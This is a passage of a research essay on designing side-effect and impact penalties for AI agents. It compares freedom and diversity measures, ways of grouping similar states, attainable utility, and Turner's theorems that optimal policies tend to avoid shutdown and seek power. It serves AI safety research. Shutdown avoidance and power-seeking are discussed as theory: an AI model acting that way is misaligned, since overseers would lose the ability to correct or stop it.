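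This approach requires coordinates for every option and leaves many pairs of option sets unranked, because often neither set's convex hull contains the other's. Ryan (2012), in *Freedom of Opportunity*, adds that the axioms are less basic than one might like, since one of them already refers to the convex hull. The bigger problem is that options in the middle add nothing to measured freedom. Klemisch-Ahlert accepts this for freedom of speech, where she thinks the extreme opinions people may express are what matter. Van Hees objects that a country that permits only the two extremes would then have more freedom of speech than one that permits everything except the far right.

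Klemisch-Ahlert also combines range with number. One way is to rank a set higher only if it does at least as well on both, which leaves even more pairs unranked. Another is to rank sets by one criterion and use the other to break ties. A hundred storerooms again outrank a workshop if number comes first, and if range comes first, options in the middle affect the ranking only when two sets have equal ranges.

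Van Hees tried to keep more of the original framework by making independence depend on distance. In his version, if a new option is added to two tied sets, the set farther from that option becomes the freer one, and the tie remains if the distances are equal. A set that already ranks higher stays ahead unless the new option is closer to it than to the other set. These plausible conditions lead to a contradiction if the distance from an option to a set is the distance to its nearest member.

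Measuring diversity by an option's distance to the nearest member of a set can lead to a contradiction. Suppose the options are holidays in Greece of one, two, three or four weeks. By indifference, {1} ∼ {4}. The three-week holiday is farther from 1 than from 4, so adding it gives {1, 3} ≻ {3, 4}. The two-week holiday is one week from the nearest member of each of these sets, so adding it preserves the ranking and gives {1, 2, 3} ≻ {2, 3, 4}. But by the same reasoning, adding the two-week holiday before the three-week one gives {2, 3, 4} ≻ {1, 2, 3}. Van Hees obtained the same contradiction with the distance to the farthest member. A mixture of nearest and farthest distances fails under a somewhat stronger axiom. Averages and sums of distances avoid these contradictions, but they conflict with the requirement that an almost identical option should not add more than a clearly different one.

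These results show that a designer can't attach a distance to the independence axiom and keep the other axioms, though they don't rule out every distance-based measure. Pattanaik and Xu themselves took a different approach in 2000, counting groups of similar options instead of single options.

In *Essential Alternatives and Freedom Rankings*, Puppe and Xu count only essential options, which are those whose removal from a set would reduce the freedom it offers. One way to find them is to list the preferences a reasonable person might have and take every option that ranks first under at least one of them. Puppe and Xu compare two sets by pooling their members, finding the essential options in the pool, and counting how many of these each set contains. If every option is always essential, this method is the same as the counting rule.

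Suppose there are three reasonable preferences. One ranks the workshop first, one the library and one the storerooms, and all three rank lower-numbered storerooms above higher-numbered ones. In the full list, the essential options are a, b and c1. Suppose also that Y locks c1 to c90. Of these essential options, X leaves b and c1 open, while Y and Z each leave a and b open, so X ties with both. But the pool for comparing Y with Z has no storeroom below c91, so c91 becomes essential and Y beats Z by three essential options to two.

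A single number for each outcome cannot reproduce this pattern, so their ranking cannot serve as a penalty. Puppe and Xu give another example in which the strict rankings form a cycle. They prove that their ranking is transitive only if the essential options in every set are the best ones under a single ranking of the options, with ties allowed. They also acknowledge that their ranking ignores similarity. In the comparison with X, Y gets no credit for keeping c91, although c91 is almost the same as c1.

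The table applies these rules to the options still open after each action. If the storerooms were merged into one kind, Y would leave three kinds, and X and Z would leave two each.

| Ranking | What it gives up | Verdict on the options left open |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Counting | nothing | X (101), then Y (12), then Z (2) |
| Fixed weights, 1 for each kind | indifference | Y (2.1), then X and Z (2 each) |
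| Set inclusion | indifference | Y above Z; X not comparable with either |
| Count capped at 3 | the half of independence about removing a shared option | X and Y tie, both above Z |
| Range | independence | Y above Z; the place of X depends on the coordinates |
| Essential options, as above | all three axioms and transitivity | X ties with Y and with Z; Y above Z |

### The case for counting

Counting has one clear advantage over these alternatives, which is that it needs only a list of options and no judgement about how valuable or similar they are. Foster defends it on this ground. If we know nothing that distinguishes the options, there is little point in objecting that a count ignores their other features. A designer may also have good reason to avoid such judgements, because people disagree about what is alike, and a penalty that treats two states as one doesn't protect someone who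 cares about the difference.

Counting also fits the way many people use the word "freedom". Ferreira et al. found in *Freedom counts* that a large majority of participants ranked sets by size when asked to rank them by freedom, and that this held across countries. When the same participants ranked sets by welfare, their rules varied considerably. This supports counting as an account of the concept of freedom. It supports counting less strongly as the basis for a penalty meant to protect whatever people will want later, because that goal is closer to welfare. Van Hees assumes that diversity affects freedom, and notes that the philosopher Ian Carter argues against this.

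Still, counting involves some judgement of how alike options are. Van Hees proves that the counting rule satisfies his distance-based version of independence only if all options are equally far from one another. Counting makes {x, y} tie with {z, y}, so y has to be as far from x as from z, and repeating this for other options makes all the distances equal. By that standard, a designer who counts states has accepted that storeroom c17 differs from c18 as much as it differs from the workshop. Probably nobody decided this, and it follows from which details someone chose to record, perhaps for reasons unrelated to side effects.

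## Deciding which states are alike

A penalty that gives near-duplicate states less weight needs some way to identify them. Stuart Armstrong's *Reversible changes* (2019) shows that whether the same physical event can be undone depends on which differences between states people care about. In his thought experiment, a robot has to cross a shallow pool with a bucket of water at its edge, and taking the fastest route would knock the bucket into the pool. The water in the bucket has a slightly different balance of salts from the water in the pool. If people care only about the amount of water, the robot can refill the bucket. If they care about the exact salts, undoing the damage takes a lot of work, and if they care about the exact molecules, nobody can undo it.

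A designer could decide which states are alike based on what the agent perceives, how the environment behaves, a list of features, a representation the agent has learned, or what people say. All of these merge some states and separate others in ways that people would not.

### What the agent can perceive

In *best reasons for pessimism about impact of impact measures*, Krakovna listed her doubts about impact measures, the wider family that includes side-effect penalties. She was most concerned that things people don't care about, such as heat dissipation, convection currents and the positions of air molecules, would dominate these measures in the real world. She also pointed out that at this level of detail, every action is irreversible, including doing nothing, and each course of action leads to different states.

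Relative reachability can fail when every exact molecular arrangement counts as a separate state. Suppose the agent takes one step and can then no longer reach any of the arrangements it could have reached from the baseline. It has lost every baseline option, just as it would have by breaking a vase. The penalty is the same for both actions, so no penalty weight β makes the agent avoid one and permit the other.

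Krakovna suggested that limits on perception might help. If the agent can't see air molecules, states that differ only in the molecules' positions look the same to it, as they do to people. But people also can't see some things that matter a great deal to them. Her example was poisonous gas in a room, where an agent with human-level senses would treat the safe room and the deadly one as the same state. She therefore did not want to restrict agents to what people can perceive, and concluded that filtering out irrelevant factors automatically seems difficult.

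Coarse perception also doesn't merge trivial differences that are easy to see. A camera sharp enough to distinguish a whole vase from a broken one can probably record shadows and confetti too, and the penalty for sealing a drawer with 100 visible arrangements is still 0.995. Lowering the resolution doesn't reliably help, because an important change can be harder to see than a trivial one, as when a missing heart pill changes fewer pixels than a moved curtain.

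### States that behave alike

The gas would eventually become noticeable, when people in the room fell ill. This suggests comparing states by what can happen next instead of how they look.

Computer scientists have a precise version of this idea, called bisimulation. The designer sorts the states into groups so that any two states in the same group meet two conditions:

- Each action earns the same immediate reward in both states.
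- Each action has the same probability, from both states, of leading to each group.

Putting every state in its own group always meets these conditions. The useful grouping is the coarsest one, which has the fewest groups. Two states that share a group in it are bisimilar, and an agent can plan with the groups instead of the states without losing any reward. If the only reward is for keeping the vase whole, a room with a vase and a million dust patterns has two groups, one for the whole vase and one for the broken one.

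The result depends on the reward. Suppose the designer uses the agent's task reward, which rewards carrying a box across the room, and the state of the vase doesn't affect the robot's movements. States with a whole vase and states with a broken one then earn the same rewards and lead to the same groups, so bisimulation merges them, just as it merges states that differ only in dust. But the penalty is supposed to detect the difference between a whole vase and a broken one. A side effect is by definition something the task doesn't require, so the task reward often doesn't depend on it.

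With no reward, the first condition has no effect. If every state is in one group, the second condition holds because every action leads to that group with probability 1. The coarsest grouping therefore merges all states into one, and relative reachability is always zero.

Bisimulation is also all or nothing. If a door to a reward opens on 90% of attempts in one state and 91% in another, the two states are not bisimilar. A bisimulation metric replaces the yes-or-no answer with a distance:

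ρ(s, t) = max over actions a of [(1 − γ) · |r(s, a) − r(t, a)| + γ · W(s, t, a)]

Here r is the reward, which lies between 0 and 1, and γ is a discount factor below 1. W is the average distance between the states that follow action a from s and those that follow a from t, using the pairing of outcomes that makes this average smallest. W depends on ρ, but if we start with every distance at 0 and recalculate repeatedly, the distances converge to a single answer. Bisimilar states have distance 0.

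In the three-kinds example, the agent stays in whichever end state it enters, so the formula reduces to ρ(s, t) = |r(s) − r(t)|. If the reward is 1 in the workshop and 0 elsewhere, the library and the storerooms are at distance 0 from one another. If the reward is 1 in both the workshop and the library, the library is instead at distance 0 from the workshop. Very different rooms can be at distance 0 because the metric measures differences in reward.

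One way around this is to use several reward functions and take the largest distance that any of them gives. Two are enough here, one that rewards only the workshop and one that rewards only the library. The three kinds are then at distance 1 from one another, and any two storerooms are at distance 0, as desired. But if the designer admits every possible reward function, some function gives a reward of 1 in c17 and 0 in c18, and the same holds for any other pair of end states, so all pairs are at distance 1. Van Hees found that equal distances of this kind underlie the counting rule. Bisimulation therefore merges all the end states when there is no reward and keeps them all separate when every reward function is included. Any useful result in between depends on which reward functions the designer chooses.

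The designer could ignore rewards and compare only the pattern of moves into and out of each state. In the hall, this merges the workshop with the storerooms, because the agent reaches every end state in one move and can't leave any of them. It also fails to merge two storerooms if one is a step farther away.

In the comments on Armstrong's post, Donald Hobson sketched a different way to judge states by their consequences, without reference to human values. It uses descriptions of the world that remain useful for prediction. An observer can use the total energy of a closed system to predict its energy next year, while a scrambled code computed from the positions of all its particles is useless a second later. Hobson's robot gets an hour to act and an hour to reverse its action. It then compares the useful descriptions with what they would have been if it had done nothing. If the salt balance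 of the bucket affects a nuclear reactor, spilling the water leads to a large and predictable difference, so the robot leaves the bucket alone. If someone was about to tip the bucket into the pool anyway, the robot makes no difference by spilling it.

Armstrong replied that what counts as the same to people can vary widely. Someone who just needs a liquid would accept tinted alcohol in place of the water, but if the bucket holds a dead man's last bath water, any change to it is irreversible for his widow. Hobson's rule would merge the bath water with tap water, because the difference has few predictable physical effects apart from the widow's grief, and the rule gives grief no special weight. The rule would probably also separate states that differ in large but unimportant ways, such as the course of a river on an uninhabited planet. Hobson was unsure whether any rule of this kind would work.

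### Distances over chosen features

A designer can also describe each state by a list of features and measure how far apart the lists are. The choice of features matters much more than the distance formula. Alexander Turner's *Worrying about the Vase* gives total particle displacement as one possible measure of the distance between states. By that measure, moving a piano across the room is a much bigger change than wiping the only copy of a family's photographs from a disk.

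On AXRP, Krakovna proposed choosing features that make the representation as coarse as possible while still capturing every difference that affects the human reward function. If people prefer green vases to red ones, the representation has to include colour, but it can probably leave out the exact positions of the molecules in the vase. This rule is close to bisimulation with the human reward in place of the task reward. It describes the target well, but to apply it exactly, a designer would already have to know which differences people care about.

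Without that knowledge, the designer has to guess which features to list, and states that differ only in an omitted feature are wrongly treated as the same. If the list covers furniture but not air quality, the room with poisonous gas again counts as identical to the safe one. Adding separate penalty terms for the vase, the carpet and the cat has a similar problem, though a general feature such as "is this object intact?" covers far more cases than one term for each object.

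Extra features increase the distance between near-duplicate states. Suppose the kind of room counts for 3 units of distance, and the designer also records ten trivial details of each room at 0.3 units each. Two storerooms that differ in all ten details are then 3 units apart, as far as a storeroom and a workshop that share them. A designer who adds up features can therefore repeat the mistake of counting states by giving trivial differences too much weight.

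Even with good features, the designer has to choose a scale. Many measures convert a distance into a similarity by raising e to the power of minus the distance. The table shows this conversion for two cars of different colours at distance 0.1 and for a car and a train at distance 3.

| Scale | Similarity of the two cars | Similarity of the car and the train |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Distances divided by 10 | 0.99 | 0.74 |
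| Distances as given | 0.90 | 0.05 |
| Distances multiplied by 10 | 0.37 | almost 0 |

All three rows put the options in the same order, but the first treats a car and a train as mostly the same option, and the last treats two cars as mostly different options.

In a comment on Armstrong's post, michaelcohen suggests a way to find features without listing them by hand. The designer would look for high-level features for which existing human behaviour amounts to optimising something simple, and penalise irreversible changes to those features. People work hard to keep buildings standing and put almost no effort into arranging air molecules, so the method might well separate these two. It would do less well with things people value but rarely have to act on, such as breathable air.

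### Representations that the agent has learned

A capable agent has already learned a representation of its surroundings, and the designer might be able to reuse it. On AXRP, Krakovna gave the example of a household assistant that walks around a room and handles objects. As it learns to carry out tasks for people, the higher layers of its neural network may come to represent concepts like "green vase" and "red vase". The designer could define the penalty over combinations of these features. She hoped this would include enough information about human preferences that the designer wouldn't also need to weight the states, but she wasn't sure and hadn't tried to implement it.

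A commenter on *World State is the Wrong Abstraction for Impact*, another of Turner's posts, argued more confidently that a useful agent won't give any weight to the air it displaces when it moves, because the air doesn't affect its goals. If people matter to its plans, the commenter reasoned, the agent will give them a lot of weight in its representation, so the designer gets a useful impact measure without extra work.

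This seems too optimistic, because the argument shows only that an agent will represent whatever affects its own success. A robot that has only ever carried boxes has little reason to represent a vase beside its path, just as bisimulation under the task reward merges the intact vase with the broken one. Krakovna's version is more promising because a household assistant's tasks involve many of the things people care about. But its success depends on how varied those tasks are, and a network may still merge objects that none of its tasks required it to tell apart.

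A network that learns by predicting images has the opposite fault. It has to represent shadows and confetti to predict the next image accurately, and these may take up more of the representation than the heart pill does. The designer would still have to decide which of the learned distances matter.

Another comment on the same post raises the problem that variables in a world model need not correspond to anything real. Someone who believes in ghosts can care how happy the ghosts are. Similarly, two states could be far apart in an agent's representation because of a difference that exists only in its model. As Lindner and colleagues warned, the representation can also change as the agent learns, and the penalty would change with it.

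### Asking people

Armstrong concluded from the bucket that no measure of low impact can work without some information about human preferences. The robot has to distinguish when it must not kick the bucket from when it may and when it should, and he argued that only human preferences separate these cases. He didn't think the measure needed all of those preferences, because people with very different values can agree on what counts as low impact. In *Simplified preferences needed; simplified preferences sufficient*, he suggests that people of all political and moral views could accept the advice not to smash vases needlessly and not to worry about convection currents.

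Krakovna also doubted that a useful measure could be value-neutral, but she saw no great need for it to be. She thought it more important that designing the measure be easier than the general problem of learning what people value. As evidence that this is possible, she pointed to RLSP, a method that infers preferences from the state in which the agent finds the world, without anyone having to tell the agent what they are. If a vase is still intact in a busy room, for example, people have probably been taking care not to knock it over.

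Fairly rough judgements of likeness may also be good enough. One commenter on Turner's post argued that optimising a slightly wrong objective may cause a catastrophe, but slightly wrong functions in an impact measure would probably do less harm. In the hall, it matters little whether two storerooms have a similarity of 0.95 or 0.99. But a much larger error, such as treating the workshop as a storeroom, would leave the workshop unprotected.

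People can be asked to judge only a sample of the pairs of states. The 102 end states in the hall form 5,151 pairs, and a model with a million states has about 500 billion, so a feature-based or learned measure has to supply the remaining judgments. People's answers also depend on the purpose they have in mind. A red car and a blue car may be the same to someone who wants to get to work but different to someone choosing a car to buy. If the designer follows the majority, the widow's bath water merges with any other water, but very little merges if the designer keeps apart every pair that anyone distinguishes.

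These judgements also go out of date. A comment on *World State is the Wrong Abstraction for Impact* suggests that people group states by what they can do in them. Money fifty steps to the left is much the same as money fifty steps to the right because its owner can fetch it either way, and money on the moon is much the same as money on Alpha Centauri because both are out of reach. Land ownership, the commenter's historical example, once extended upwards without limit. The height made no practical difference until aircraft arrived, and then the concept had to change. A penalty that merges states because nobody can currently use the difference between them may fail to protect options that later technology would make valuable.

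### Whether attainable utility avoids the question

Turner rejected the search for a distance between states. In *World State is the Wrong Abstraction for Impact*, he argued that people find an event impactful when it changes their ability to get what they want, regardless of how much it changes the world. In his reply to Krakovna in the LessWrong discussion, he said that relative reachability needs a sensible representation of the world and a perfect distance metric, while attainable utility needs neither.

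His method uses reward functions over the agent's observations. One function might give a reward for each blue pixel the agent sees. To compute the penalty, the agent has to predict its own observations, but it never has to decide how different two states of the world are or how much weight each should have. The gridworld versions use states only because the agent can observe the full state there.

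In Turner's supporting example, an agent can paint part of a wall yellow, but only now, and it can't remove the paint in any reasonable time. It can also wreck its surroundings, now or at any later time. Relative reachability penalizes the paint more. Every state the agent could have reached from the baseline has an unpainted wall, so painting makes all of them unreachable. If the agent wrecks its surroundings, it can still reach the wrecked states, which were also reachable from the baseline. With rewards over pixels, the paint hardly matters, because the agent can look at another part of the room.

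The example is a fair objection to relative reachability over raw states. But another contributor pointed out that a version defined over features could have the same benefit. If the features leave out the wall's colour, the paint adds no penalty. They thought that attainable utility handles such cases well because reward functions tend to depend on only some aspects of a state, and a designer can choose features that do the same.

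Krakovna's main answer, in the comments on Armstrong's post, was that observations don't supply the missing information about values. She accepted that a measure could give the same result under every representation that captures what people care about. But a value-neutral measure has no information about what people care about, so its representation may not capture it. The measure could then give the same penalty for kicking a valuable bucket and a worthless one. Armstrong made the same point about random reward functions. Some may depend on the salts in the water and others may not, and the choice between them determines whether the robot protects the bucket.

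Turner replied that the robot would walk around the bucket, since kicking it would disturb most of the reward functions. That works in the original story, but Armstrong answered that the robot will sometimes need to kick a bucket, and that an agent that avoids every large loss to any conceivable reward function can't do anything. Krakovna noted that the designer can partly deal with this through the penalty weight, β. If the robot is on its way to put out a fire, a low β will let it kick the bucket. This accounts for how urgent the task is, but β is the same for both kinds of bucket.

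Michaelcohen's comment offers the best defence of Turner's position. For most reward functions, the molecules in the bucket are interchangeable, so the loss from spilling it is roughly the cost of making the same mixture again. The penalty would therefore be larger for an expensive mixture than for a cheap one, even without any information about human preferences. This handles the industrial case well but not the bath water, which would be cheap to copy even though no copy could replace it.

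Turner's notes to the post include a similar condition, that the ontology can't treat everything as a single state and must be able to represent what the person cares about. An agent without a gas detector doesn't meet this condition for poisonous gas, because the gas won't affect its reward functions over observations until someone collapses in view of the camera.

The disagreement is partly about what the penalty is for. Turner wanted to stop agents from gaining power at people's expense, and he thought worrying about molecules missed this point. An action that gives an agent control over much of the world will probably affect its ability to pursue almost any goal, so the choice of representation may matter less for such actions. For smaller side effects, such as a spilled bucket or a locked workshop, the designer still has to make sure the observations and reward functions capture the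 change.

### Copies of states in theorems about power

The same question came up in Turner's work on power. In *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) define an agent's power in a state as, roughly, the reward it could obtain from there by acting optimally, averaged over many possible reward functions. They draw each state's reward independently from the same distribution. Under this assumption, the counting penalty equals the chance of losing the best end state.

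One of their examples has eleven states where the agent can stay forever, one of which represents shutdown. If the agent cares enough about the distant future, its best policy is to settle in whichever of these states has the highest reward. Each is equally likely to have the highest reward, so the optimal policy avoids shutdown for 10/11 of reward functions. Adding more states where the agent can stay brings this fraction closer to 1.

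But the fraction depends on how many states represent shutdown. If the model splits shutdown into n copies, the fraction of reward functions that favour avoiding it falls to 10/(10 + n). With ten copies it is one half, and with a million it is about one in 100,000, so the conclusion reverses even though nothing in the world has changed. Turner and colleagues acknowledged that they could not prove much of interest without independent rewards, because a well-chosen distribution can favour any action. They suspected the result would also hold for more realistic goals, such as cleaning a room or making coffee.

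In *MDPs are not subjective*, Turner answers critics who said the results depend on arbitrary modelling choices of this kind. He had once agreed with them. His example is the video game Pac-Man, where a ghost can catch the player and end the game. Most reward functions favour staying alive, because a finished game stays in one state for ever. A critic could ask why the finished game shouldn't count as five googolplex identical-looking states. Counting it that way would make most reward functions favour dying at once.

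Turner replies that the agent's implementation and the dynamics of the task determine the model. If the agent receives game screens as input, each distinct screen is a state. Anyone can check that the agent's encoding does not distinguish five googolplex versions of the final screen. We may be uncertain about how an agent encodes its states, but that doesn't let us assume any encoding we like.

This is a good answer for someone who wants to predict what an existing agent will do, but it is less useful to a designer, who has to choose the encoding. Another researcher similarly objected that the subjective decision enters through the choice of agent architecture. Turner agreed that there isn't a single correct architecture, and claimed only that nothing subjective remains once the architecture and the rewards are settled.

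A critic quoted in the same post gives a harder case. Suppose a student records every action on a blog that nobody reads, and the model includes the blog in the state. No two sequences of actions lead to the same state, so the diagram of possible moves becomes a tree. If the student always has two actions, 2ᵗ states are possible after t steps from any starting state, so every state has the same power. The extra states here are part of the encoding, so nobody can dismiss them as imaginary.

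Turner accepted that power is equal everywhere in such a model, but only if the log keeps recording the agent's choices even after something has destroyed the agent. He thought this made the log unlike any ordinary object, such as a security camera. The critic replied that a deterministic world whose laws also run backwards would already contain such a log in the positions of its air molecules. Someone who knew the exact present state could work out every past action, except that actions with identical effects could not be told apart.

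Both thought the answer might lie in the distribution of rewards. Realistic goals are structured, and simple ones mostly don't depend on the log. Turner said a designer could build a preference for simple reward functions into the definition of power. States that differ only in the log would then usually have similar rewards, which amounts to treating them as near-duplicates.

Including a log in the state also disables relative reachability. Once the agent does anything, its log differs permanently from the one in the baseline, so it can't reach any of the baseline's future states. The penalty is again the same for breaking the vase and stepping to one side. Software agents often keep a record of their actions, so a designer could easily make this mistake by including the whole file system in the state. Leaving the log out restores the difference between the two actions, but the agent then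 isn't penalized for erasing a log people need.

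## Measuring a set of options by the distances between them

After a designer decides how similar any two end states are, the penalty still needs a rule for combining those pairwise judgements into one number for a whole option set. Economists, ecologists and computer scientists have proposed many such rules, and most of them fail on simple examples.

The hall with 102 end states can serve as a test once we assign distances between those states. Suppose any two storerooms have a similarity of e^−0.01, or about 0.990, and every other pair of end states has a similarity of e^−10, or about 0.00005. Measures that need a distance use 1 minus the similarity, so any two storerooms are 0.00995 apart and all other pairs are 0.99995 apart. As before, X locks the workshop, Y locks 90 of the storerooms and Z locks all 100.

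The table shows the value of the whole set under five measures and how much of it each action destroys.

| Measure | Whole set | Lost with X | Lost with Y | Lost with Z |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Number of options | 102 | 1 | 90 | 100 |
| Number of groups | 3 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Largest distance | 1.00 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Sum of nearest distances | 2.98 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 1.99 |
| Magnitude | 3.01 | 1.00 | 0.0009 | 1.01 |

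If the storerooms are near-duplicates, the penalties for X and Z should be about the same, and the penalty for Y should be very small. Only magnitude and the number of groups give that result.

### Counting groups of similar options

*On diversity and freedom of choice* (Pattanaik and Xu, 2000) counts groups of similar options instead of individual options. Its rule needs only a yes-or-no judgement about whether two options are similar. It sorts the options into as few groups as possible, such that any two options in the same group are similar. The number of groups is the diversity of the set. A train and a red car make two groups, while a blue car and a red car make one, so the rule avoids the bad tie that independence produced.

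Bossert, Pattanaik and Xu (2002), in *Similarity of Options and the Measurement of Diversity*, set out the three axioms behind this rule:

- **Indifference.** All sets with a single option tie.
- **Monotonicity.** Take a set in which all the options are similar to one another. Adding an option that is similar to all of them changes nothing, and adding one that is dissimilar to at least one of them increases diversity.
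- **Composition consistency.** Suppose A is at least as diverse as B, and C is at least as diverse as D. C and D each contain only mutually similar options, C has nothing in common with A, and D has nothing in common with B. Then A and C together are at least as diverse as B and D together, provided that adding C to A increases the number of groups. A matching condition covers strict rankings.

Only the group-counting rule satisfies all three axioms on a finite list of options. But the proviso in the third axiom refers to the number of groups, the quantity the theorem is supposed to justify, so the axioms give the rule less independent support than they seem to. Lahiri's *On Diversity and Freedom of Choice* (2001) derives the same rule from a different set of conditions.

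A more practical problem is that similarity often fades gradually. Suppose the storerooms lie along a corridor, each 0.01 from the next, and two rooms count as similar if they are at most 0.5 apart. The hundred rooms then form two groups, for instance c1 to c51 and c52 to c100. If Y leaves only c91 to c100 open, it destroys one group, just as X does by locking the workshop. With a threshold of 1, Y destroys nothing. The designer has to pick the threshold, and a slight change in it can alter a penalty by a whole unit.

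The rule also doesn't measure how dissimilar two options are, only whether they are dissimilar. Van Hees points out that if a blue train and a red bus count as dissimilar, they offer as much freedom under the rule as a blue train and a glass of red wine. If every option is dissimilar to every other, the rule only counts the options.

Finding the smallest number of groups can also take a long time. It is the same problem as colouring a graph, in which lines join the dissimilar options, with as few colours as possible. Nobody knows a fast method that works for every large graph. This doesn't matter in the hall, where the three groups are obvious.

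### The largest distance in the set

Another simple rule judges a set by how much its two most dissimilar members differ. Rosenbaum proposed it for freedom of choice in 2000, and Bervoets and Gravel later gave axioms for a version that needs only a ranking of pairs by dissimilarity. They avoided numerical distances because biologists would probably agree that a chimpanzee and a bee differ more than a trout and a salmon, but not that the first pair differs exactly twice as much. This concern is reasonable, but a penalty has to subtract an amount from the reward, and a ranking of pairs doesn't provide that amount.

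Even with numerical distances, the rule is useless in the hall, because the largest distance stays at 0.99995 as long as two end states of different kinds remain. An agent could lock the workshop and 99 storerooms without any penalty, because the library and one storeroom would still be open.

Bervoets and Gravel use three axioms. Two-option sets rank by the dissimilarity of their members, and adding options never reduces diversity. Both seem harmless. Under the third, if a set A is at least as diverse as B and C together, B and D together, and C and D together, then it is at least as diverse as all three combined. (B, C and D must have no options in common.)

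The third axiom is the one to reject. Let A contain the workshop and the library, and let B contain only the workshop, C only the library and D only a storeroom. The three rooms are equally dissimilar from one another, so A is exactly as diverse as any two of them together. The axiom then requires A to be at least as diverse as all three rooms together, which means that adding the storeroom to A does not increase its diversity.

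Bervoets and Gravel accept that their rule has this weakness. In their own example, walking and taking the train offer as much diversity as walking, cycling, driving and taking the train. They suggest breaking ties by comparing the second most dissimilar pair in each set, then the third, and so on. In the hall, however, this tie-break restores the order that counting gave. X leaves 100 pairs at the large distance, Y leaves 21 and Z leaves one, so the set left after X ranks ahead of the set left after Y.

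Averaging the distances fails in the opposite direction. The average is 0.049 for the whole set, because most pairs consist of two storerooms, but it rises to 1.00 after Z, so locking every storeroom would count as a twentyfold improvement. *Measuring Diversity* (Mironov and Prokhorenkova, 2024) gives an example with 16 points in a square. The average distance is 0.91 when four points are piled on each corner, but only 0.71 when the points are spread evenly over the square.

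### Adding the distance to the nearest option

The economist Martin Weitzman proposed a more careful measure in 1992. It starts with one option, which gets a fixed value (taken here as 0), and adds the others one at a time. Each new option adds its distance to the nearest option already present, so an exact copy adds nothing.

However, the total can depend on the order in which the points are added. Take three points on a line, at 0, 1 and 2. Adding them from left to right gives 1 + 1 = 2, but adding 0, then 2, then 1 gives 2 + 1 = 3.

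Nehring and Puppe's survey *Diversity* reports Weitzman's condition for avoiding this. The order makes no difference exactly when the distances form an ultrametric, which means that among any three options, the two largest distances are equal. The points 0, 1 and 2 fail because their distances are 2, 1 and 1. The hall passes because two storerooms and the workshop have distances of 0.99995, 0.99995 and 0.00995, and any three rooms of different kinds are equally far apart. Distances form an ultrametric if the options fit into a tree of kinds and subkinds and the distance between two options depends only on how far up the tree their branches meet. Distances in a learned representation usually won't fit such a tree.

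For other distances, Weitzman used a recursion:

V(S) = max over options i in S of [V(S without i) + d(i, S without i)]

Here d(i, S without i) is the distance from i to its nearest neighbour among the remaining options. For the points 0, 1 and 2, removing the middle point first gives the maximum. The remaining set {0, 2} has a value of 2, and the middle point is 1 away from its nearest neighbour, so the total is 3.

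Trying every option at every stage takes a long time for large sets, but Bossert and colleagues showed that a simpler procedure gives the same ranking. Each stage finds the option closest to its nearest neighbour, breaking ties by the distance to the second nearest, and so on. It records the distance to the nearest neighbour and removes the option. With the three points, the procedure first removes the point 1 and records a distance of 1, then records a distance of 2 for the remaining pair.

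#### Cranes and the last of a kind

In *What to Preserve?*, Weitzman (1993) applied the measure to the 15 species of crane, combining the genetic distances between them with rough estimates of each species' chance of dying out in the wild within 50 years. The whooping crane had a 35% chance, but it has several close relatives, including the Eurasian crane, which had a 2% chance. The sandhill crane had a 1% chance and no close relatives. A small reduction in the sandhill crane's risk would add about two and a half times as much expected diversity as the same reduction for the whooping crane.

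The two African crowned cranes are close to each other and far from all the rest. One had a 19% chance of dying out and the other 6%. Weitzman calculated that moving one percentage point of risk from the safer species to the more endangered one would increase expected diversity. The shift lowers the chance that both survive and the chance that both die out by 0.14 percentage points each, but losing the whole lineage reduces diversity far more than losing one of the two species.

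Fixed weights could not produce this behaviour. In the hall, locking 99 storerooms incurs a penalty of 0.985, and locking the hundredth adds another 0.99995.

#### Small distances add up

But locking the first 99 storerooms should add almost nothing to the penalty. Each storeroom is 0.00995 from the nearest other storeroom, and the measure sums these small distances with no upper limit. The penalty for Y is 90 × 0.00995, or about 0.90, nearly as large as the penalty for locking the workshop. An action that locked 101 storerooms and left others open would be penalized more than X. With 1,000 storerooms, locking 990 would be penalized almost ten times as much as locking the workshop.

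So the measure passes the duplication test only for copies at a distance of exactly 0, but the copies a designer is likely to encounter differ slightly.

The problem comes from link indifference, one of the axioms that Bossert and colleagues give for this measure. It allows an extra option to make up exactly for a shorter distance. For example, two options that are 3 apart must tie with the points 0, 1 and 2, because the distance of 2 between the ends and the distance of 1 from the middle point to either end add up to 3. Repeating this trade lets many small differences replace one large difference. The hundred storerooms alone have a value of 0.985, almost the same as the workshop and the library together, and 102 storerooms would outrank that pair.

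The general recursion has further faults. Nehring and Puppe note that an option can add more to a larger set than to a smaller one. With the three points, adding 2 to {1} increases the value by 1, but adding 2 to {0, 1} increases it by 2, from 1 to 3, even though 1 is the nearest option in both cases. A penalty built on this recursion could therefore be larger for losing an option that had more alternatives. Dowden (2011), in *An axiomatic approach to diversity*, gives a case in which two sets have the same value even though one option is farther from one of the others in the first set, and the sets are otherwise the same.

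### Effective numbers

Ecologists often express diversity as an effective number. *Applications of the Vendi score in genomic epidemiology* explains that a Vendi score of v means a collection is as diverse as v completely dissimilar items. Unlike a sum of distances, an effective number can level off as near-duplicates accumulate.

Magnitude is an effective number for a set of points with distances between them. Write sᵢⱼ for the similarity of options i and j, with sᵢᵢ = 1. Give each option a weight wᵢ so that, for every option i,

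Σ over j of sᵢⱼ · wⱼ = 1

The magnitude of the set is the sum of the weights. An option that resembles no other gets a weight of 1. Options that resemble one another get smaller weights, because each one's total includes the weights of the others. Two options with similarity s each get a weight of 1/(1 + s), so their magnitude is 2/(1 + s), which is close to 2 when they are very different and approaches 1 as they become identical.

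For n options that all have the same similarity s to one another, the magnitude is

n / (1 + (n − 1)s)

As n grows, this approaches 1/s. With s = 0.990, ten storerooms count as 1.009 options, a hundred count as 1.010, and no number of them can count as more than 1.0101.

The whole hall has a magnitude of 3.0097. X reduces it by 0.9998, Y by 0.0009 and Z by 1.0098. If the agent locks the storerooms one at a time, in any order, locking the first 99 reduces the magnitude by 0.010 in total, and locking the last reduces it by 0.9998.

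Magnitude also avoids van Hees's objection to measures that depend only on the extremes. Suppose that opinions lie on a scale from 0 to 10 and that the similarity of two opinions is e^(−d), where d is the distance between them. A country that permits only the two extremes scores 2.00. One that permits all 11 whole-number positions scores 5.62, and one that permits all of them except 10 scores 5.16. Banning one extreme therefore lowers the score, but by far less than banning everything in the middle.

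#### How copies can lower the score

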